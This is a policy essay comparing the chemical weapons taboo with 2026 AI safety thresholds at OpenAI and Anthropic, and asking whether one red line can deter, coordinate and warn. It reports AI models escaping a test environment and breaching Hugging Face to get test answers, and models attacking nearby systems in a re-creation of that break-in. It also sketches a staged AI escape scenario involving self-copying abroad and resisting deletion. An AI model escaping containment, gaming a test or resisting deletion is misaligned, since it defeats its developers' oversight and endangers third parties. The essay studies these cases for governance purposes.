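The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Erosion of the Norm of Using Chemical Weapons* (2025) argues that the norm against chemical weapons is wearing away, and points to violations involving Russia and North Korea as well as Syria. Price had acknowledged some warning signs, including allegations against Sudan and the killing of the North Korean leader's half-brother with the nerve agent VX. The list of suspected cases has since grown, and the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) expresses great concern about the "growing number of allegations of chemical weapons use globally".

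Another objection is that the taboo never protected everyone. The political scientists Tezcür and Horschig argue that outside governments react weakly and inconsistently when they consider the victims beyond the civilised order. An article in War on the Rocks similarly argued that, in practice, British lives count for more than Sudanese ones under the norm. If so, a would-be user of chemical weapons learns more from the response to the last chemical attack on people like its intended victims than from the general rule.

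The optimistic view has a problem too, since it is hard to say what would count against it. E-International Relations' *Syria and the Future of the Chemical Weapon Taboo* lists what commentators believed the norm had survived by 2016, including the absence of a strike, the Security Council's failure to assign blame for Ghouta, and the poor prospects for prosecuting anyone.

Whether the taboo survived Syria depends on what people expect it to do. It did not protect Syrians. Most governments still seem to have treated it as a shared limit, since no wave of states armed themselves with sarin because Assad had used it. The later cases show that some governments did not, and nobody can tell how many of those cases would have happened without Syria.

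The line held partly because most governments' own restraint had never depended on Assad's. In American Legion's *The World's Red Line*, Price noted that states with chemical weapons had fought scores of wars against enemies who could not retaliate in kind, and had still not used them. These states are like the companies in the earlier model that would stop at a shared line even if they expected others to go on. A crossing makes them less confident that others will stop, but it doesn't change what they do.

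### What Ghouta changed, and what chlorine did not

By August 2013 the war had caused more than 100,000 casualties without drawing in the United States. Price observed that the attack on Ghouta did draw it in. Within weeks, Obama was preparing to strike, and Syria had agreed to give up its chemical weapons. The OPCW won the Nobel Peace Prize that year.

The attack alone does not explain this reaction. Iraq used chemical weapons repeatedly in the 1980s, and the Reagan administration largely played it down. Price thinks events in 2013 would have gone very differently if Obama had done the same. Obama's statement a year earlier had helped shape how people interpreted such an attack, and it made silence embarrassing for him in particular.

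Chlorine attacks received much less attention. Chlorine kills few people at a time, and its symptoms are easy to confuse with other breathing problems. But evidence was available early. The Telegraph collected soil from the area, had it tested and published the results within three weeks of the first attack in Hama. Helicopters hit the small town of Kafr Zita at least 17 times, and residents told investigators they had lost track of which attack happened when.

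In his history, Price argues that chemical weapons still shock people because armies have seldom used them, so civilians have never become used to them as they have to bombs. Dozens of small attacks a year make them somewhat less novel. Foreign governments still reacted strongly to Khan Shaykhun and Douma, but by then it took sarin or pictures of dozens of bodies to provoke that reaction.

Douma surrendered six days before the missile strikes that answered the April 2018 chemical attack. A member of the town's negotiating committee said that pressure to surrender grew after the attack because of "the absence of any international deterrent". An activist described locals realising together that nobody would protect them. Everyone in Douma knew about the red line and knew that everyone else had seen it crossed for years. This common knowledge helped Assad because it made it harder for any group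 to argue for holding out until help came.

A red line around one weapon can also draw attention away from other weapons. During the 2018 offensive on the Ghouta suburbs, rescuers counted 19 chlorine attacks and more than 23,000 other projectiles. In *Syria and the chemical weapons taboo* (2016), Michelle Bentley argues that applying the taboo to Syria made the crisis worse.

### How far the comparison goes

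Obama's red line drew on a ban that was more than a century old. Governments prohibited shells filled with poison gas in 1899 and the use of such gases in war in 1925, long before the present convention. They could also point to past restraint. When American senators debated Iraq's attacks in the 1980s, some remarked that even Hitler had not used gas on the battlefield. AI red lines have no comparable history of law and restraint, so the survival of the chemical weapons taboo is weak evidence that an AI red line would survive being crossed in the same way.

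The incentives differ too. Most armies can do without sarin, while an AI company that holds back alone may lose customers. But AI companies aren't fighting a civil war, so a penalty that Assad could ignore might deter them.

Price thinks delegates in 1899 found it fairly easy to ban gas shells because no army yet had them as a standard weapon and few people thought the ban important. This part of the history is more encouraging for AI, because governments might likewise find it easier to agree on limits for abilities no AI system has yet than to take away ones companies already sell.

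Verification is the most discouraging part of the comparison with AI. A copy of an AI model fits on a few hard drives, whereas chemical weapons leave victims, fragments and traces in the soil. The OPCW also had a treaty, trained inspectors and its own network of laboratories, and it suspected from 2014 that Syria was hiding something. Even so, inspectors found the hidden bombs only after the government that hid them had fallen, and they confirmed the destruction of 42 of them in August 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

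## Two company safety thresholds tested in 2026

Unlike Obama's red line, which was for another government, the red lines in OpenAI's and Anthropic's published safety frameworks apply to the companies themselves. Anthropic had promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, but it withdrew that promise in February 2026. OpenAI had promised to stop developing any model that became too skilled at cyberattacks, and in August it found that one of its models might have reached that point.

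### What OpenAI had promised

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three dangerous abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and improving AI itself. Each has two thresholds. A model at the "High" level needs strong safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development, because it could do severe harm even if it is never released. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

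A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. If a model meets either condition, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

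The word "specified" makes this promise weaker than it sounds, because a company can specify a safeguard before building it. But elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk while development continues. In April 2025, OpenAI had not written the Critical standard and said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

OpenAI also judges itself. An internal group of company leaders assesses the test results and makes recommendations. Top management can accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees this process.

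### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the week of 20 July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model. OpenAI had turned off its usual safeguards for the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

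Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, quoted several experts who thought OpenAI had crossed its own red line. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, said it looked "awfully like" one of the models had met the Critical criteria, and asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of the definition supported Calvin. The models had worked on their own over a weekend and combined several previously unknown flaws.

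Johnson also pointed out the best counterargument, which is that the phrase "of all severity levels" might require a model to find even more serious flaws, such as one that gives an attacker control of an operating system's core. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network replied, in effect, that if this break-in didn't count, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models had reached Critical. It said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report. Whether the models had crossed the threshold was therefore disputed, and OpenAI, which would have had to halt if they had, was also the company that could settle the dispute.

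A similar argument had arisen in February, when critics said OpenAI had released a High-level model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards its framework required. OpenAI answered that those safeguards applied only when high cyber ability came "in conjunction with" the ability to work alone for long periods, and said the model had not shown this second ability. Johnson argued that the models in the July incident clearly had.

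OpenAI later rated GPT-5.6 Sol High and said that Astra, a different model, was the first it had designated Critical, which implies that neither of the July models qualified as Critical. OpenAI published three statements about Astra in August and early September, but did not explain in any of them which part of the Critical definition the more capable July model had failed to meet.

### From "cannot rule out" to "Critical"

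On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the threshold. OpenAI had come to this conclusion only the night before. It had told the White House it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a wider slowdown. Much of it affected reinforcement learning, a training stage in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results.

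| Date | What OpenAI had found | What it did about training and other work |
|---|---|---|
| After the July incident | Two of its models had breached Hugging Face | Stopped some advanced training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks |
| 7 August | Astra might be Critical | Paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Monitoring and containment needed to improve | Continued smaller runs but kept its largest planned run on hold |
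| 28 August | New safety and security requirements were in place | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Astra was Critical | Kept some small experimental runs on hold |

The formal designation came in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. It also got a perfect score on a test of building attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen these flaws in training, so the company prepared another test from 20 more recent ones. During that test, Astra discovered and used two previously unknown flaws.

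OpenAI said in the same statement that Astra's safeguards were good enough for a release "soon". Most users would get a restricted version, while a small group of testers would have the most advanced cyber abilities at first. By December, Astra was one of the company's public models.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

People who think the policy worked can point to a real delay. OpenAI wrote that securing its research systems had brought "great cost and delays", and it estimated that its new monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing costs of the work it covered. Under the new rules, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is false. Like the Norwegian mobilisation directive that Schelling admired, this rule sets the default in advance, so stopping doesn't depend on anyone's courage.

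The safeguards also seem to have improved. In a test of attempts to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got past Astra's own refusals, although other safeguards might have caught it.

In another test, OpenAI recreated the conditions of the July incident and gave the models a chance to attack nearby systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them 56 percent of the time, and Astra never did. The difference is large, but OpenAI designed both the safeguards and the test. A model trained to avoid one kind of break-in may be less restrained in situations that look different.

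Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, saw the pause as a positive sign. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she argued that slowing down should mean taking "enough time" to meet a reasonable safety standard, not waiting for a fixed period. By that measure, OpenAI had no reason to stop work that already met its stricter rules.

The opposing reading starts with the word "halt", because OpenAI continued some training and testing of Astra throughout August, when it already suspected that the model was Critical. OpenAI also had no published Critical standard to work towards. On 18 August, it was still promising to "evolve" the framework, which it had expected to update before any model got this far.

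The order of events also favoured OpenAI. It restarted its large run three weeks after saying that Astra might be Critical, and four days before formally designating the model Critical. When it made that designation, it could say that the necessary safeguards were in place and there was nothing left to halt.

OpenAI could probably defend every step under its framework, which tells staff to begin work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold and requires a halt only once the model has crossed it. But someone who read "halt further development" in 2025 would hardly have expected some development to continue. Under the categories described earlier, OpenAI's response to the crossing was partial.

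The threshold may not have caused most of the slowdown. In August, OpenAI mentioned both the Hugging Face break-in and Astra, but in September it attributed the two-week pause to the break-in, in which Astra had played no part. A company without any framework might also have stopped training after its models attacked another firm. The threshold had a clearer effect afterward, when OpenAI applied its strictest security rules to Astra and began monitoring every use of the model with tools.

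Employees may also have influenced OpenAI's decision to pause. Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more of the company's researchers would have left if it had not paused. He also warned that market pressure could determine how long such efforts last. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* made the same point, and noted that OpenAI's test agents had escaped at least three times in three weeks.

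### The pledge Anthropic withdrew

In September 2023, Anthropic became the first company to publish a safety framework. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the framework as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic ..." without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable.

The policy matched levels of dangerous ability with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels. The third level, ASL-3, was meant to stop people with basic technical training from using a model to make weapons, and to stop criminals from stealing the model. Anthropic wrote "we will pause training" if a model in training became capable enough to need ASL-3 security before that security was ready. If no temporary protection was good enough, the company would withdraw the model from customers or delete the weights, though it expected this to be rare.

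A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without similar safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, that the 2023 version had allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency". They write that many people nevertheless believed the pledge was binding, and that Anthropic did not correct them.

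On 24 February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the pledge:

| | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Strong safeguards for future models | A condition for training and deployment | A recommendation to the whole industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone |
| When safeguards are not ready | Pause training, with an exception if a rival is reckless | Delay only in certain situations that depend on competitors |
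| Plans for better safeguards | Higher safety levels, mostly undefined | A public Roadmap of goals that are not "hard commitments" |
| Public reporting | Summaries of tests and safeguards for new models | Reports on overall risk every three to six months, covering some unreleased models too |

Anthropic kept the ASL-3 protections it already had, and promised to maintain them whatever its rivals did.

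The new policy still requires Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving models that could dramatically speed up AI research. If Anthropic clearly leads and no rival is close, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If all the rivals with such models can make that argument themselves, Anthropic must delay until it matches their safeguards.

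Neither rule applies in a close race with at least one careless rival, which is also when a company is under the most pressure to cut corners. If every company adopted the second rule, they could all be careful or all be careless without breaking it, since each would be waiting for evidence about the others.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main stated reason was that the total risk depends on every developer. If it paused while others continued, it argued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this situation had not yet arisen. The argument resembles the version of the containment model in which a company that continues alone takes its rivals' customers.

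In a post accompanying the new policy, Anthropic (2026) also admitted that its thresholds had been harder to judge than it expected. Its models had passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that it was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

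When Anthropic was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, it treated the threshold as crossed and added the safeguards. That was cautious, but a company that isn't sure its own model is dangerous will struggle to persuade governments and rivals to act. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would create agreement about the danger, but wrote that this mostly "did not play out in practice".

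The higher safety levels might also be impossible for one company to meet alone. RAND had said that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would likely require help from the national security community. Anthropic could have kept its pledge by defining the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose. OpenAI faces the same temptation to set easy requirements as it defines its Critical standard.

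Williams and Freund also report the argument that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. If admitting it could mean a costly pause, the people judging the evidence would be under pressure to find that the model fell just short, which would give the public a misleading picture of the danger.

The timing of the change is a reason to take this worry seriously. On 10 February, Anthropic concluded that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not reached one of the old thresholds, the ability to fully automate the work of a junior researcher. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) wrote that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, it removed that threshold and kept only a much higher one for AI research.

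Anthropic did not face an imminent pause when it removed the old threshold. Crossing it would have required ASL-3 security, which the company already had, and a written case that it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing harmful goals. It had just published a similar report on Opus 4.6 without waiting for the model to cross. Still, Anthropic removed the threshold when it could barely say that it was below it, and an issuer can avoid a crossing that way.

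### What critics said

Williams and Freund thought the change made it more likely that Anthropic would release a model with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, such a release would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps action by regulators. But they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, so the change worried them less than it worried others.

They also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding anything in return. They argued that if no company can be careful unless others are too, Anthropic should be pushing much harder for regulation.

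The new measures rely heavily on the judgement of Anthropic, which chooses the goals in its Roadmap and decides whether it has met them. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reported in October that it had completed one goal almost three months early. It had built an automated system to find ways around its protections against biological and chemical weapons, and had compared the system with the work of outsiders who had competed for rewards. This is useful progress, but goals that a company expects to achieve don't show what it would give up for safety.

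Despite these objections, Williams and Freund were fairly positive overall. They wrote that Anthropic could keep the pledge and actually pause, keep it and use the exception when the time came, or drop it and explain why. Using the exception would have tempted the company to argue that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot. They preferred an honest withdrawal to a promise Anthropic would not have kept.

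An open withdrawal does have advantages over a silent breach. Governments, employees and rivals can stop relying on the promise, and the company's other promises may remain believable because it has shown that it will announce when it drops one. If someone had discovered a secret breach, people would have had reason to doubt the rest of the policy.

But the reason Anthropic gave could apply to almost any safety promise that puts a company at a disadvantage, since a careful company can nearly always say that a less careful one will overtake it. Anthropic also withdrew the pledge before keeping it required any sacrifice. People who had joined or supported the company because of the pledge could reasonably wonder which of the new commitments would last. Anthropic was still willing to make sacrifices for some principles, as its refusal of the Pentagon's terms that same month showed.

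### Later changes

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, was the fourth revision since February. None of the revisions restored the old pledge. In April, the company clarified that it was still free to pause when the policy did not require it to. Version 3.4 states that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases, but does not promise that it will pause.

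Other changes affected who can check the company's work. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that advises on the policy, gained the power to request external reviews of the risk reports and to approve the reviewers. But from July, Anthropic had to share completely unredacted reports with at least 200 employees instead of all regular staff, so fewer employees can read the full reports and object to them. Anthropic said some of the information might be too sensitive to share so widely, especially as the company grew.

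Anthropic also had trouble defining the remaining threshold for AI research. In version 3.4, a model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI probably helps double the pace of progress. If progress normally multiplies the effective scale of AI training by 9 in a year, doubling the pace means multiplying it by 81 in a year, which would normally take two years.

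A steady pace of progress does not cross the threshold, even if progress would be much slower without AI. For example, human researchers might be running out of ideas, so that AI does half the work of keeping progress at its usual pace. Anthropic would not consider this a crossing, although it would already depend heavily on AI to build AI.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, even though no threshold required it to. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company wanted time to improve the model's behaviour and make its weights harder to steal. Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, on top of dozens already moved. It might extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

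In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but wanted companies to slow down. Amodei proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more powerful model could help build the next one. Anthropic would try a shorter wait of 14 days.

### How the two lines did their jobs

| Job | OpenAI's Critical threshold | Anthropic's pledge to pause |
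|---|---|---|
| Deterrent | Threatened nobody, though critics could hold OpenAI to its wording | Threatened nobody, and withdrawing it cost Anthropic some trust |
| Coordinating | No rival stopped because of it | Rivals copied the framework, but no pause ever tested whether they would follow |
| Alarm | Told the public about a dangerous model before release | Could have sounded an alarm through a pause, but Anthropic withdrew it first |

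#### Was anyone threatened?

Both thresholds were company promises, so any threat of consequences for breaking them had to come from outside. The EU's AI Act requires leading developers to have a policy of this kind, as Nolan noted, but OpenAI decided what to put in its own. The pressure came mainly from watchdogs, journalists and employees. The published wording let them ask whether OpenAI had kept a particular promise instead of complaining that it was reckless.

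Anthropic's experience suggests that a company can withdraw such a promise and still prosper. It lost the trust of some supporters, but its shares began trading in November after a very successful public offering. Other companies may conclude that they would suffer little for weakening a line.

Delaying may also cost less than companies fear. Nolan reported that Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7 percent when the market opened after the company announced the delay. This is weak evidence, since investors may have been reacting to rumours that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. A six-week delay is also much easier to accept than an open-ended halt.

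#### Did rivals stop, copy or retreat?

Anthropic did not stop when OpenAI slowed down. On 14 August, a week after OpenAI's first announcement about Astra, Anthropic said its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. OpenAI described its wider slowdown four days later. Axios wrote that "neither is stopping", though both companies were taking precautions.

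Part of the reason is that the two companies had no threshold in common. Under its old policy, Anthropic studied cyberattack skills but set no threshold for them, and it dropped the category in version 3.0. Even if Anthropic had wanted to stop where OpenAI did, its policy had no threshold there. Eleven other companies have adopted frameworks like Anthropic's since 2023, according to Williams and Freund, and governments have drawn on them for new laws. The companies copied the practice of setting thresholds but did not agree on common ones.

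There is little sign so far of the retreat that Williams and Freund feared. OpenAI slowed its work six months after Anthropic withdrew its pledge. But OpenAI had just suffered an embarrassing break-in, so the slowdown doesn't show that Anthropic's decision had no influence. OpenAI's next framework will be a better test of that influence.

OpenAI's existing framework lets it reduce its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones. OpenAI must announce the change, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic's old exception lacked that last condition, so Anthropic could have lowered its standards to match those of a careless rival.

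#### What did the public learn?

OpenAI's threshold was most useful as a public warning. OpenAI told the public within a day that an unreleased model might be dangerous, which companies don't usually do. It had a published definition that the model might meet, which gave it a reason to speak and helped readers understand the news. A press report on US Representative Ted Lieu's website described OpenAI's statement alongside calls in Congress for an AI Kill Switch Act. Those calls also followed the summer's security incidents, so they can't be attributed to the threshold alone.

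The threshold gave the public an incomplete warning. People learned about the Hugging Face break-in because it had happened to another company, and nobody learned from the threshold how dangerous the unreleased July model was. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares, and investors may find the first "Critical" model impressive as well as frightening. The delay and the restrictions on Astra make it harder to dismiss the announcement as advertising.

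Anthropic now publishes more about risk than it did under the old policy, but the information is less useful as an alarm. Few people will read 186 pages, and those who do can't assume that others have. Williams and Freund thought a pause under the old pledge would have been a credible signal of danger. They thought a report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies releasing the model would not provoke the same reaction.

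The November delay was also a public signal, but Anthropic had not tied it to a published threshold. Amodei said the decision was proactive and that no incident had caused it. Without a threshold for comparison, outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic's next model had come close to something dangerous or the company was only being careful.

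## Whether one line can do all three jobs

OpenAI's Critical threshold gave the public an early warning about Astra, but it carried no threat, and no rival stopped there. Even with better wording, it would be hard to make one line do all three jobs, because a point that suits a warning is often unsuitable for a threat, and rivals might not think to stop at either point.

### What each job asks of a line

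| | Deterrent | Coordinating | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the line should be | Where the issuer would really respond | Where each party expects the others to stop, even if the danger starts elsewhere | Early enough to leave time to act |
| How sharp it must be | Sharp enough that the issuer can't easily deny a crossing | Very sharp, since the parties may have no judge | Simple enough for the public, even if experts argue over borderline cases |
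| Who must know about it | The target, which must also know the penalty | All the parties, each of which must know that the others know | Officials and the public, who must also know that others have heard |
| Whether to name a response | Yes | Only if some parties would rather go on alone | Not necessarily, but somebody should have to investigate |
| How many crossings it can bear | Perhaps none, if the issuer has no good excuse for silence | Depends on how sure the parties were of one another | Several, if people see that somebody looks into each one |

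An AI system might escape from its developer in stages. At first it copies itself in a closed test because a tester told it to, and later it does so without being told. Then a copy turns up on a server abroad, and eventually a copy abroad resists deletion.

Unprompted copying inside a test would make a good alarm, because the company would still have time to improve its containment. Copying to a server abroad makes a better stopping point for rivals, because "no copies outside" is easy to find and remember. But ministers might not dare to ban chip sales until a copy resists deletion.

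If governments attach the chip ban to the early stage anyway, they may have to threaten more companies than they are willing to punish. If ten systems a year copy themselves unprompted in tests, but ministers are willing to impose only one ban a year, each company has a 10 percent chance of losing $10 billion. Its average loss is $1 billion, less than the $2 billion it gains by giving its agents more freedom. If only two systems a year escape, and the ban is attached to that later stage instead, each company has a 50 percent chance of being banned and an average loss of $5 billion. That is enough to deter it, but the line then gives warning only after a system has escaped.

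A threat can also discourage a company from reporting its own stray copy, which it is often the first to discover. If outsiders would find one copy in four, reporting it costs the company $10 billion for certain, while hiding it costs $2.5 billion on average. Williams and Freund saw the same incentive to hide a violation in Anthropic's old pledge.

Governments could reduce the penalty for companies that report themselves, but only within a narrow range. The reduced penalty has to be more than $2 billion, or a company could cross the line, confess and still profit. It also has to be less than $2.5 billion, or hiding the copy would be cheaper than reporting it. If inspectors could find half of all stray copies, the upper limit would rise to $5 billion, so better detection makes it easier for one line to be both a threat and an alarm.

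### How damage spreads between jobs

A failed threat can end a company's restraint even if that company never feared the penalty. The company may expect its rival to stop at "no copies outside" either because the rival would stop anyway or because the rival is afraid of a chip ban. If s is the chance that the rival would stop without a threat, and b is the chance that a rival who wouldn't is deterred by the ban, the company's confidence in the rival is

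s + (1 − s) × b.

If s is 50 percent and b is 80 percent, the company is 90 percent confident that its rival will hold back, well above the 60 percent it needs in order to stop. After a stray copy turns up and no ban follows, b might fall to 10 percent. The company's confidence then drops to 55 percent, which is too low for it to stop, so it crosses the line.

The line is likely to become less effective as an alarm next. Once several companies run copies abroad, another copy draws little attention, and the ministers have learned not to expect a response from one another. By then no one uses the line, though it is still in the official documents.

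The same crossing can have a better outcome, even if there is again no ban. The hosting firm's press conference might frighten people. Within a week, the companies might publicly promise one another to keep their systems contained, and several ministers might say they will support a ban next time. A year later, parliament might make the ban automatic.

| | Before the crossing | Threat fails, alarm ignored | Alarm heard, no law yet | Law in force |
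|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the rival would stop without a threat | 50% | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Chance that the ban would deter it otherwise | 80% | 10% | 10% | 70% |
| Confidence in the rival | 90% | 55% | 64% | 88% |
| Company's choice | Stop | Cross | Stop | Stop |

The companies' promise needs to raise s by only ten percentage points to keep the line in use until the law is in place. Without the promise, all the companies might have crossed the line before parliament voted. But a promise between companies is weak protection for a whole year, and one more incident could undo it.

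If s is above 60 percent, the company will stop even when b is zero, so a failed threat does little damage to the line's ability to coordinate. This is roughly what happened with Syria, where most governments' restraint didn't depend on anyone punishing Assad. AI companies probably have a lower s, so their restraint depends more on the threat.

The summer of 2026 provides some evidence that an alarm can build support for enforcement. After the Hugging Face break-in, other developers quickly found similar, previously undiscovered or undisclosed incidents of their own, as Matias and Zhang (2026) describe in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*. An American policy outline, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), then cited "a string of near misses" as a reason to put independent examiners inside AI companies and punish those that hide known risks. These responses show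 that people noticed the alarm and that some wanted enforcement, but not that any developer now fears punishment.

A red line for a few large companies also gives no warning about AI models that anyone can run at home. Matias and Zhang were more concerned by a June demonstration in which University of Toronto researchers showed that such freely available models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads.

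### What AI researchers said about red lines

AI researchers disagree about whether to draw a red line at automated AI research. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four used to. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at non-profits.

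Twenty of the 25 interviewees considered automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But they were split on red lines, which the interviewers defined as limits that "should trigger a big response by AI developers or governments". Even the supporters saw three main difficulties: specification, enforcement and timing.

Concrete red lines tend to be poor measures of the risks they stand for. A score on a test of research skills is easy to check, but a model could pass the test and be harmless, or fail it and still do most of a company's research. "Autonomous self-improvement" describes the danger better, but there is no agreed way to measure it.

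*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) found a similar trade-off in the conditions for relaxing a treaty's limits on AI. Conditions that are easy to verify are generally less accurate signs of whether the danger has passed. Finke also expected companies with money at stake to work hard to meet the wording of a condition, whatever its purpose.

A threat or a shared stopping point needs a line that people can check, even if that line is a somewhat inaccurate guide to the danger. But an alarm can use a vaguer sign if it is a better guide, since it may at first lead only to an investigation.

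One company researcher thought it would be "a nightmare" to get people to prove they were obeying the rules. Others thought enforcement would probably require authoritarian control or surveillance that nobody could justify.

A line could hold back useful work if it comes too early and be useless if it comes too late. One company researcher thought people might reach a near-term threshold and find that it was "not that big of a deal". Such a mistake would do much less harm if the line were an alarm than if it were a ban. Officials would have wasted some time on an investigation, while a ban would have set a company back by a year.

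Almost all of the researchers favoured some kind of transparency, and five clearly preferred it to rigid limits. They suggested measures such as mandatory reports on how far companies have automated their research. In effect, these five wanted a warning without a threatened response. But one former company researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", because a crude rule is easy for outsiders to understand.

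The study is better evidence of which objections well-informed people raise than of how common those objections are. Field and colleagues did not choose participants at random, and only about one in seven of those they invited took part. The interviews also predate the break-ins and slowdowns of 2026, which may have changed some people's views.

The transparency proposals are more urgent because 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to keep more of their most capable coding and research systems for internal use. The public can't be alarmed by a system it doesn't know about, so someone would have to make companies report it.

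### A warning level and a stopping level

An issuer can avoid some of these conflicts by drawing one line for the alarm and a later one for the threat. *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2024) proposes placing a "yellow line" before the red lines that scientists agreed in Beijing. A model below the yellow line would need only basic testing, while one above it would need stricter safety checks.

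The laboratory and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, turned this idea into a framework with green, yellow and red zones. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a later version by Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, covers open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

| Zone | AI models in general | Open-weight models |
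|---|---|---|
| Green | Routine use with monitoring | Full release |
| Yellow | Stronger safeguards and controlled use | Staged release, or access for approved users only |
| Red | Suspend development, use or both until the risk is lower | Suspend release and reassess the model |

The main advantage of two levels is that a harmless crossing of the yellow line needn't weaken the red one. If a system copies itself in a closed test, the company can add safeguards and officials can investigate, and nobody expects a chip ban. The governments' threat to act if a copy gets out then stays credible. But the yellow response still has to happen, because if companies routinely ignore it, people will reasonably doubt the red response too.

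Early results show how a warning level can become uninformative when most models have crossed it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2025) reports tests of 18 models from seven families, including GPT, Claude and DeepSeek. None crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. But most were already in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, and the laboratory couldn't rule out that most were also in it for biological and chemical risks.

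When nearly every model is in the yellow zone, people learn little from hearing that a particular model is in it. A warning level works better if it separates unusual models from ordinary ones, or if the people who set it explain why they consider most current models risky.

The two levels also have to be far enough apart to leave time to act. If models take four months to get from yellow to red and a government needs a year to pass a law, the law passes eight months too late. Finke used similar reasoning to recommend four months' notice for leaving a treaty on AI. The fastest construction of a leading AI data centre had taken about four months, so other members would have roughly that long to react if a country outside the treaty started to catch up.

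Open-weight models need an earlier warning because nobody can recall them. Tse and colleagues recommend judging such a model by what a well-resourced group could make it do after removing its safeguards. If testers discover only after release that a model belongs in the red zone, the developer can no longer stop its use, and the rest of society has to strengthen its defences.

Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. Selected security partners tested it first, other users then got access through the company, and Z.AI published the weights only after completing its safety tests. This is the developer's own account, but it shows that a yellow response can put practical limits on a release.

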